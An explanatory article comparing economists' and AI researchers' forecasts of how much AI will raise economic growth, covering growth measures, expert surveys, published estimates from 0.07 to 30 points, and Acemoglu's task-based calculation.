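# Economists and AI researchers on how fast AI will transform the economy

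## What a growth forecast says

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces, usually 2 or 3 percent in rich countries. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists and AI researchers have been publishing forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will add to annual growth over the next decade. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), these forecasts range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. After ten years, a country would be 1 percent richer than it would have been without AI at the low end of that range, and about thirteen times richer at the high end.

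Some of the gap exists because the forecasts are for different quantities. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen of them. The smallest, 0.07 percentage points a year from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, is for total factor productivity in the United States. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points is for American labour productivity. The 30 points come from a simulation of the world economy by the research institute Epoch AI. The simulation's lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

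### GDP, labour productivity and TFP

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth is the percentage rise in that total after adjusting for inflation. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes it as the number of people times their average income. Total output can therefore grow just because there are more people, so a GDP forecast doesn't directly show how rich people will be.

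Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Give every worker a second machine and it will probably go up, even if nobody has learned anything new. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it goes up only when the same people and the same machines produce more. Nobody can observe it directly. Economists start from an equation such as

Output = TFP × K^α × H^(1−α)

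where K is the stock of buildings and machines, H is labour adjusted for skill, and α is a number between 0 and 1, usually about a third. They work out how much growth the changes in K and H explain and put the rest down to TFP. The economist Moses Abramovitz called this leftover the "measure of our ignorance", and it is a large one. For American private business between 1948 and 2013, Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, gives growth in output per hour of 2.5 percent a year. A more educated and otherwise changing workforce accounts for 0.3 points of that, and extra capital relative to output for 0.1. TFP accounts for 2.0.

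Jones counts the investment that TFP growth brings about as part of TFP's contribution. When TFP rises, it becomes worthwhile for firms to buy more machines, so labour productivity rises by more than TFP. In the equation above, the multiplier is 1/(1−α), or 1.5 if α is a third. This is roughly why economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, could estimate in the same study that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The same conversion turns Acemoglu's 0.07 into about 0.1. Confusing the two measures can therefore put a forecast off by half, which is far too little to explain the gap between 0.1 and 30.

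### A higher level or a faster rate

A technology can make an economy richer once, or it can make it grow faster from then on. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to illustrate a one-time gain. Output per hour grew faster than usual while electric light was spreading. Once the market was full, growth returned to its earlier rate, but output per hour stayed permanently higher. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. The dynamo and the microscope, the other two inventions in the paper's subtitle, stand for technologies that speed up productivity growth for longer.

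Cunningham quotes a 2023 example from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. In it, generative AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and such work makes up 60 percent of the economy, so output rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. If the gain takes ten years to arrive, it adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing after that. If the economy would otherwise grow 1.5 percent a year, after 20 years it would be about a third larger without the AI gain and nearly 60 percent larger with it.

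Now suppose that AI also helps people come up with new ideas, and that this permanently raises annual growth by one percentage point. Output then almost doubles in 20 years. For about 17 years, the extra growth adds less to output than the 18 percent level effect. By year 50, the level effect still adds 18 percent, while the extra growth has made the economy more than 60 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

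Most of the forecasts in Cunningham's table cover ten years or so, and over that span the two effects can produce the same number. A forecast that AI will add 1.5 points a year might describe a technology like the light bulb halfway through its spread. The same research can also produce very different headlines. One Goldman Sachs report forecast both an extra 1.5 points a year of American productivity growth and a 7 percent rise in global GDP, which is a total for the whole period.

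### What the percentages add up to

An economy that grows at an annual rate g for n years ends up (1+g)^n times its original size. Because growth compounds, the effect of the higher rates is hard to judge by intuition.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
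| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 33,000 times | 1 billion times |

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend reading such a table from right to left, first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years and then looking up the growth rate. Doubling people's income, which already seems like a lot, takes 4.7 percent growth a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stays at 2 percent for the next five years, doubling output within 15 takes about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten.

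Some people do predict the rates at the bottom of the table. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for 10 to 15 percent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* for 30 percent or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 percent a year. At that rate, a salary of $50,000 would grow to $1.6 billion in 15 years. Presumably nobody expects such growth to last that long, but even one year of it would expand the economy as much as 15 years of growth at 4.7 percent.

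### Two percent for 150 years

Both sides start from the same historical record. Income per person in the United States, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. That is a nearly 17-fold increase, or 2 percent a year. In Jones's data, growth has been remarkably steady. Income per person fell almost 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it had passed its old peak. Growth averaged 2.5 percent a year in the post-war period from 1950 to 1973, and 1.8 percent from 1973 to 1995. The best period Jones lists, the internet boom of 1995 to 2001, averaged 2.55 percent.

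Surprisingly, growth stayed at about 2 percent even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. One interpretation is that no technology, including AI, changes the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) suggests that growth would perhaps have slowed without those inventions, and that AI may be the next one to keep it at 2 percent for a while. He calls this reading pessimistic but possible, and he also thinks AI could raise growth substantially. Growth of 2 percent is also fairly recent. In Western Europe and the United States, income per person grew by about 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, then by 1.24 percent up to 1900, and by nearly 2 percent after that.

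Some countries have grown much faster. South Korea's income per person rose by about 7 percent a year for more than 30 years, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *East Asia's Miracle*, and the World Bank puts China's average GDP growth since 1978 at over 9 percent a year. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that double-digit growth has happened many times, but as catch-up growth. A poor country can adopt machines and methods that richer ones developed, while the United States can't copy other countries on that scale. East Asia is therefore good evidence that factories, cities and workforces can change fast enough to support growth of 7 or 9 percent a year, but weaker evidence that new technology can be developed fast enough to do so.

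### When growth counts as explosive

Explosive growth usually means growth of 30 percent a year, which doubles output every two to three years. The definition comes from Davidson, who asked whether the world economy could grow ten times faster than its recent 3 percent. One of his examples is the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Another is the path from the first commercial mobile phone, a $10,000 device with half an hour of talk time, to billions of smartphones, which would have taken four years.

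Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, keep the 30 percent threshold but require world output in a given year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Without this requirement, a full recovery the year after a catastrophe halved output would count as explosive growth, because output would have grown 100 percent. Growth theorists sometimes use "explosive growth" in a stronger sense, to mean a growth rate that keeps rising without limit. A world economy that settled at a steady 40 percent growth a year would meet Davidson's definition but not this stronger one.

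Other writers use different thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to about 20 to 30 percent a year. The difference between 20 and 30 percent matters. In Epoch AI's simulation, growth can pass 20 percent once machines do 30 percent of all useful tasks, but Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* estimates that 30 percent growth, which it calls the "strict bar," requires machines to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Moll and Imas argue against expecting growth of 10 percent or more in the next 10 to 15 years, but they have bet only that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. A year of 12 percent growth would count against their argument without losing them the bet.

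On Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker forecast 10 percent growth by 2035 and expected economists to call the forecast insane because it was so high, and people in AI to call it insane because it was so low.

### What GDP leaves out

Statisticians calculate GDP from prices, so a free service adds almost nothing to it, however useful it is. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure this missing value for AI chatbots. They asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum of money, picked at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate the average value of access, which came to $124.50 a month. For 115 million users, that makes $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion the previous summer. Worldwide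 consumer revenue from these tools was about $14 billion in 2025. A later survey raised the estimated value to $183 billion for July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*.

The valuations behind this average are heavily skewed. In response to hypothetical questions, half of the users said they would give up the tools for about $11, while 12 percent said they would turn down even $500. The total is only a little over half a percent of American GDP. If statisticians had counted the whole increase between the two surveys as output, it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth. That is more than the entire yearly effect Acemoglu estimates, but tiny compared with explosive growth.

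Changes in quality are harder to measure. A dollar spent on AI now buys a much better model than it did a year ago, and unless the price index accounts for that, the official figures understate how much AI the economy is producing. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to correct the US figures using changes in the prices that developers pay for access to AI models. Forecasters also have trouble accounting for quality. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 0.15 points a year, one of the lowest in Cunningham's table, doesn't account for better or entirely new products.

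The IMF warns in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) that GDP figures may also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include enormous capital spending, and understate the productivity gains that later spread through other industries.

Some benefits would barely register in GDP even with perfect price data. The blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) uses health as an example. If AI-assisted research gave the average person several more decades of healthy life, GDP would include the spending on the treatments but not the value of the extra years. A forecast of 3 percent growth is therefore compatible with AI changing people's lives a great deal, and expecting such changes is not by itself a reason to forecast 30 percent.

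### Who the economists and the AI researchers are

In this dispute, an economist is anyone trained or employed in economic analysis, whether at a university, a central bank or an AI company. An AI researcher builds AI systems or studies what they can do. Press coverage tends to group professional forecasters and company heads like Amodei with the researchers, although the three groups have different knowledge and incentives.

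The labels "economist" and "AI researcher" also overlap. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their case for explosive growth at an AI research institute, using models from the economics of growth. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and growth reaches 18 percent a year in his scenarios with Donghyun Suh. In September 2026 he and Jones, who teaches at Stanford and drew the 2 percent line, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) through an Anthropic institute. In their mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to American growth by 2030. In their most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. They thank Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 0.07 points, and Moll, who has bet against 15 percent growth, among others for comments.

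## How far apart the two groups are

Most published forecasts come from people who cared enough about the subject to write a paper or an essay. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead sought out rank-and-file economists and AI specialists and asked them all the same questions about the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people they call "AI experts" (27 who work at AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 "superforecasters" with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The typical economist and the typical AI expert both expect the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year up to 2030.

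### Three versions of 2030

The survey includes three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.

In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.

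In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and negotiates their contracts. Robots can work in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, an ability counts only if AI can exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how much anyone uses these abilities. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations could all delay its spread. Someone can therefore expect rapid AI progress and forecast ordinary economic growth without contradicting themselves.

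Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the best match for reality. These are the averages:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The economists were hardly more doubtful about the technology than the AI experts, and the public gave rapid progress the highest probability of any group. The AI experts disagreed with each other much more than they disagreed with the economists. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 60 percent or more, while another quarter gave it less than 17 percent.

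These odds may already be out of date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. That's a reason to take the leaders' forecasts of AI capabilities seriously, but the comparison didn't test anyone's forecasts of economic growth.

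### The growth forecasts

Respondents first forecast growth with everything taken into account, and then forecast it assuming each scenario came true. The table shows each group's median forecast, in percent a year. The brackets show the median 10th and 90th percentiles. The typical respondent thinks growth has a one in ten chance of falling below the first number and a one in ten chance of rising above the second.

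| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 2.5 (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.5) | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 (1.2 to 4.4) | 3.0 (1.2 to 5.3) | 3.7 (2.2 to 6.5) | 5.3 (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 2.5 (1.0 to 5.0) | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 2.4 (1.0 to 3.9) | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.0) | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) | 4.5 (2.5 to 7.1) |

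The figures for 2030 are averages for 2025 to 2029, and those for 2050 are averages for 2045 to 2049. The agreement on 2.5 percent for 2030 is therefore weaker evidence of a shared view than it looks. 2025 was nearly over when the survey opened, and the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after the period ends. Even someone who expects explosive growth in the 2030s could have answered 2.5 percent. The late 2040s are a better test, and for those years the AI experts' forecast is half a percentage point higher than the economists'.

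Growth of 2.5 percent is also higher than most institutions forecast. Karger and colleagues compare it with nine forecasts by government agencies, banks and other institutions for the same five years. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the White House budget office forecasts 2.8. For the late 2040s they found two such forecasts, of 1.3 and 1.6 percent, so the median economist in the survey is about a percentage point higher. AI is probably not the whole reason for that gap, because the same economists expect 2.0 percent growth in the late 2040s even if AI progress is slow.

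The two groups' forecasts differ more when they assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most tasks by 2030. The economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s rises from 2.0 percent in the slow scenario to 3.5 percent in the rapid one, while the AI experts' rises from 2.6 to 5.3 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the United States last had ten years of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001. The post-war boom averaged about 4 percent. So in the rapid scenario, the typical economist expects growth similar to that of a very good recent decade, and the typical AI expert expects growth faster than the post-war boom. At 5.3 percent a year, the economy would double in about 13 years. That would be an enormous change, but the growth rate would be only about a sixth of the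 30 percent that usually counts as explosive.

A minority of AI experts expect much faster growth than the median. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more for the late 2040s, while a quarter of economists forecast 4.5 percent or more. Karger and colleagues also pooled all the individual forecasts for this scenario, including each person's uncertainty, into one distribution per group. The 90th percentile is 8.4 percent for economists and 10 percent for AI experts. The researchers capped the scale at 10 percent to keep a few very high forecasts from dominating the results.

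The two groups' forecasts for work hardly differ. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in the United States in January 2025. Economists expect it to be 61 percent at the start of 2030 and 58 percent at the start of 2050, while AI experts expect 61 percent and 60 percent for the same dates. In the rapid scenario, economists expect participation to fall to 55 percent by 2050 and AI experts expect 54 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the economists' predicted fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI, and the rest to ageing and other trends. The typical economist also sees a one in ten chance of participation below about 45 percent in that scenario, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. Economists' modest growth forecasts therefore don't come from a belief that AI will have no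 effect on work.

### Company staff, policy staff and computer scientists

The AI experts in this survey include both company staff and policy staff. Karger and colleagues picked the company staff at random from researchers and engineers at the firms behind the leading models and at heavily funded start-ups. The policy staff, who make up nearly half of the AI experts, study AI policy at American think tanks and similar organisations and may never have built an AI system. The medians above combine the answers of company and policy staff.

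Respondents' written reasons only partly support the idea that policy staff pull the growth forecasts down. Policy staff mentioned a possible AI investment bubble more often than any other group, but company staff mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than policy staff or economists did.

A second survey counts computer scientists separately. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, puts questions about AI to the same experts every month. In February 2026 it used a shortened version of the questionnaire, which 54 economists, 126 AI experts and 51 computer scientists answered. Their median growth forecasts, in percent a year, were:

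| Period and scenario | Economists | AI experts | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2050 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2030, rapid scenario | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2050, rapid scenario | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

All three groups forecast 3 percent growth for the late 2040s, so the half-point gap in the first survey disappears. In the rapid scenario, economists and AI experts are still 2 points apart, about the same as before. About a quarter of the AI experts again forecast growth above 10 percent in that scenario, as do roughly a quarter of the computer scientists.

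The panel's members were more optimistic about the technology than the first survey's respondents. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the first survey, and the median AI expert gave it 23 percent, compared with 15. The two surveys had different respondents, but timing may also have mattered, because the first survey opened four months earlier. Although the panel's median economist considered rapid progress twice as likely, the economists' growth forecast was only slightly higher for 2050 and no higher for 2030.

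### How much weight the survey can bear

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 percent) finished the survey. The researchers then removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. Company staff were the hardest to recruit. About 2,200 invitations produced 30 completed surveys, while just under 600 invitations to policy researchers produced 27. By comparison, 38 of the 54 superforecasters approached took part.

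The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. That is decent money for a young academic but probably not for an engineer at a leading AI company. The survey also offered prizes for the best written explanations, but not for accuracy. People willing to spend a working day on this may well be more careful forecasters than their colleagues, or they may just have more time. It's hard to say whether this makes their growth forecasts higher or lower.

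The researchers could at least compare the economists who answered with those who didn't. Those who answered were younger, more often European and cited less often. Only 35 percent were in North America, although all the questions were about the American economy. The researchers had also invited every winner of the economics Nobel and other leading figures, but only two of them are among the 69 economists in the final sample.

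Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to correct for some of this. For example, economists with more than 20 years of experience made up 57 percent of those invited but 26 percent of those who answered, so each of their answers counts for more. The weights lowered the economists' growth forecasts slightly. They can't correct for differences of opinion between people with the same experience and continent, and the study had too few AI experts to weight their answers.

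Only 47 AI experts gave usable growth forecasts, which also makes their medians imprecise. Their median growth forecast was 5.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.0. The economists' median was 3.5 percent, with an interval of 3.0 to 4.0. From these figures alone, the real gap could be close to zero or as large as four points. The second survey had more than twice as many AI experts, and its results make a gap of about two points more believable. Its economists were also more eminent. Most of those who joined at the start were professors, with a median of 2,200 citations, so the low growth forecasts aren't just the opinion of junior academics.

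Anchoring is harder to rule out. Respondents saw historical data alongside the questions, and people who have just looked at decades of growth between 2 and 4 percent tend to choose a number nearby. The American economy had grown by an average of 2.4 percent over the previous five years, and every group's median for 2030 is 2.4 or 2.5. If the data pulled everyone towards the same number, the groups would look more alike than they are. But an AI expert who expects growth of 20 percent would be unlikely to abandon that view after seeing a graph, and a good forecaster should know the historical record anyway. Anchoring could plausibly hide a difference of a point or two between the typical economist and the typical AI expert, but probably not a difference of 20 points.

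### What other polls found

Other polls of economists have mostly asked whether AI will raise growth, without asking by how much. In 2025 the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its American and European panels of leading economists whether AI would substantially increase the growth of income per person over the next ten years. *AI and Growth* reports that, weighted by each economist's confidence, 46 percent of the Americans agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European results were almost the same, at 44, 50 and 6 percent.

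The word "substantial" can mean very different things. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, agreed with the statement because he thought AI would more likely than not raise productivity growth by at least half a percentage point. Acemoglu disagreed because he thought applications capable of producing large gains don't exist yet and would take time to spread through complex organisations. Their disagreement is small compared with the gap between either of them and someone who expects 30 percent growth.

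The *Financial Times* published a poll of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe on 18 October 2026. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that 54 percent expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity over the next decade. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment. The poll is good evidence that economists expect the benefits to spread beyond the United States and China, but the 54 percent figure doesn't measure the size of the gain, and half a percentage point a year could count as significant.

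AI researchers have also answered large surveys, mostly about the technology itself. In a survey of 2,778 researchers published by the research group AI Impacts in 2024, the median respondent expected AI to outperform people at all tasks by 2047. Anyone who predicts explosive growth by the early 2030s therefore expects much faster progress than the typical respondent did, unless they think such growth can begin long before AI can do everything.

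Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. After the two groups read each other's arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25 percent, ten times as high.

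These results are compatible with the 2026 surveys, although the disagreement looks much bigger. Someone who gives explosive growth a one in four chance and someone who gives it one in forty can have the same median forecast, because both think it probably won't happen. A survey that reports only medians will therefore miss much of what the two sides argue about. The tournament was also limited because its question covered almost eight decades and it compared AI experts with superforecasters, few of whom are likely to be economists. Mentioning a threshold of 15 percent may also have made such growth seem more plausible, just as historical data may make it seem less so. Still, the median AI expert thought even one year of such growth this century was unlikely.

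### Published forecasts and public statements

The published forecasts are much further apart than the surveys. These are the 14 studies that Cunningham collected, in order of size:

| Study | Points AI adds to annual growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 0.15 |
| IMF, for Europe (2025) | 0.2 |
| European Central Bank, for the euro area (2025) | 0.29 |
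| McKinsey (2023) | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Tytell (2024) | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| OECD, for the G7 (2025) | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68 to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 |
| Bank for International Settlements (2024) | 2.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 30 |

Twelve of the fourteen estimates are below 3 points, and the next highest is 18. But the twelve low estimates aren't all independent. The IMF and the European Central Bank both adapted Acemoglu's method to Europe. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, assumed rather than estimated AI's effect on productivity, using an extra 1.5 points a year and citing Goldman Sachs and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. It then calculated the effect on output.

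The two high figures aren't straightforward forecasts either. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is for a scenario where machines learn to do all human work within 20 years, and Epoch AI's 30 percent is the simulation result that Erdil himself doesn't expect. Both are also closer to total growth than to the growth AI adds, though the difference hardly matters with figures this large.

Cunningham has also drawn a chart that divides forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". According to Asterisk, almost all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 points a year, while almost all the insiders expect much more. The forecasts by Amodei (10 to 15 percent), Aschenbrenner (30 percent) and Douglas (yearly doublings) fit this description of the insiders. Moll and Imas note that Elon Musk has endorsed Douglas's prediction.

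These statements are hard to compare with a median forecast because none of them came with a probability. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both wrote about what AI "could" do to growth, and Douglas advised people to factor doublings into their thinking. An AI expert whose best guess is 5 percent growth might agree that it could reach 15 percent. In the rapid scenario, the typical AI expert sees a one in ten chance of growth above 9.3 percent in the late 2040s, and a quarter of AI experts see at least a one in ten chance of growth above about 16 percent. Amodei's range is therefore within what many of his colleagues consider possible, at least by then, but doublings are far outside it.

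Amodei's views on employment also differ from those of the typical AI expert, who is much closer to the typical economist. In 2025 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The median AI expert in the survey by Karger and colleagues expects about 5 percent in 2030, or about 7 percent if progress is rapid. The median economist expects about 5 percent, or about 6 percent if progress is rapid.

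Public statements are understandably more extreme than survey answers. Someone at an AI company who expects 3 percent growth has little reason to write an essay about it, and journalists have little reason to quote them. Company leaders also have investors to persuade, although that alone doesn't make them wrong. The survey missed these leaders largely because it drew its company sample from research and engineering staff. Economists have prominent outliers too. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would barely show in the growth figures, while the median economist expects productivity growth, measured as TFP, to be one point higher by 2030 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

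The typical economist and the typical AI expert disagree very little. Their growth forecasts are the same for 2030 and at most half a percentage point apart for 2050. Even assuming that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, their forecasts differ by about 2 points, while those of the best-known sceptics and enthusiasts differ by 10 to 100. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how likely extreme growth is, and on this question a substantial minority of AI experts differ from the economists. In the main survey, about a dozen of the 47 AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, whereas Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas are talking about the next ten years or so.

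## The case for small gains: counting the tasks AI can do

Acemoglu calculated his forecast of 0.07 percentage points a year by multiplying four numbers in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Several of the higher forecasts use the same formula with different numbers, so comparing those numbers shows fairly precisely what these forecasters disagree about.

### Hulten's theorem

In a task-based model, output comes from a large number of tasks, such as answering a complaint or stacking a shelf, and either people or machines do each one. AI raises productivity by making some of these tasks cheaper. To work out what that is worth to the whole economy, Acemoglu uses a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

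Rise in TFP ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average fall in their cost

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 1 percent of GDP and new software makes it 30 percent cheaper. The same bookkeeping then costs 0.3 percent of GDP less, and the people and offices this frees up can produce something else. If markets work reasonably well, what they produce will be worth about as much as they used to cost, so economists can estimate that TFP rises by about 0.3 percent without knowing where the bookkeepers went.

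The theorem is an approximation for small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, people may buy more of it, and its share of GDP changes. But the theorem explains how an impressive technology can have a small effect. Copywriters make up about 0.17 percent of the American workforce, according to AI Frontiers, so even an AI that wrote all their copy at no cost would free up only that share of workers.

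### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu starts with the tasks AI could do. He draws on work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each task in O*NET, a database of what people do in each American occupation, a language model could take over. The tasks Acemoglu counts as exposed to AI make up 19.9 percent of GDP.

Many of the exposed tasks wouldn't be worth automating. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images, and estimated that it would be cost-effective for American firms in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks. Multiplying the exposed share, 0.199, by 0.23 gives 4.6 percent, the share of the economy's tasks he expects AI to affect within ten years.

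For the savings, he averages two studies. Customer service workers with an AI assistant got through 14 percent more work, and people doing professional writing with ChatGPT were 40 percent faster, which makes 27 percent on average. That is a saving on labour, and labour is only 57 percent of what these tasks cost. The rest pays for things like computers and office space. So the total cost of an affected task falls by 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4 percent, and the gain for the economy is

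0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

TFP is therefore about 0.7 percent higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The final version of the paper gives a slightly lower total, 0.66 percent.

The 4.6 percent matters most. If AI did all the labour in those tasks at no cost, the saving would still be only 0.046 × 0.57, or 2.6 percent of GDP over the decade. In The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), Acemoglu said AI would have to automate about 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks to make ageing countries more competitive.

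### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early studies of AI's benefits looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. An easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. In a hard task, such as treating a persistent cough, the right action depends on the circumstances, and nobody can be sure afterwards whether it was right, because a patient may recover despite the wrong treatment. An AI system then has little to learn from except what doctors usually do, so Acemoglu expects it to do about as well as an average doctor at best. Allowing for smaller savings in hard tasks lowers his estimate of the gain to less than 0.53 percent.

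That allowance lowers the estimate by only about a fifth. The distinction matters more for justifying the 19.9 percent, because it gives a reason to think that AI will still be unable to do most jobs in ten years. AI Frontiers contrasts this with Korinek's view that difficulty is a continuum. If checking a diagnosis differs from checking a transcript only in degree, and developers keep scaling up their models, AI will probably be able to do the hard tasks eventually.

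### The same formula with other numbers

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, doubles the exposed share to 40 percent. Most of the difference comes from how the two economists read the same rating scale. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do exactly half of such a task. Since he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, he left all of them out. With 40 percent exposure and Acemoglu's other three numbers, the gain would be 1.4 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

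Arnon keeps the 23 percent but assumes the average labour saving will rise from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and he adds a timetable for adoption based on earlier technologies. He projects that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Its contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades, so AI, like the light bulb, raises the level of output but has almost no lasting effect on its growth rate. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, assumes about the same. BMO Economics reports the CBO's figure as 0.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year, which would make output 1 percent higher by 2036.

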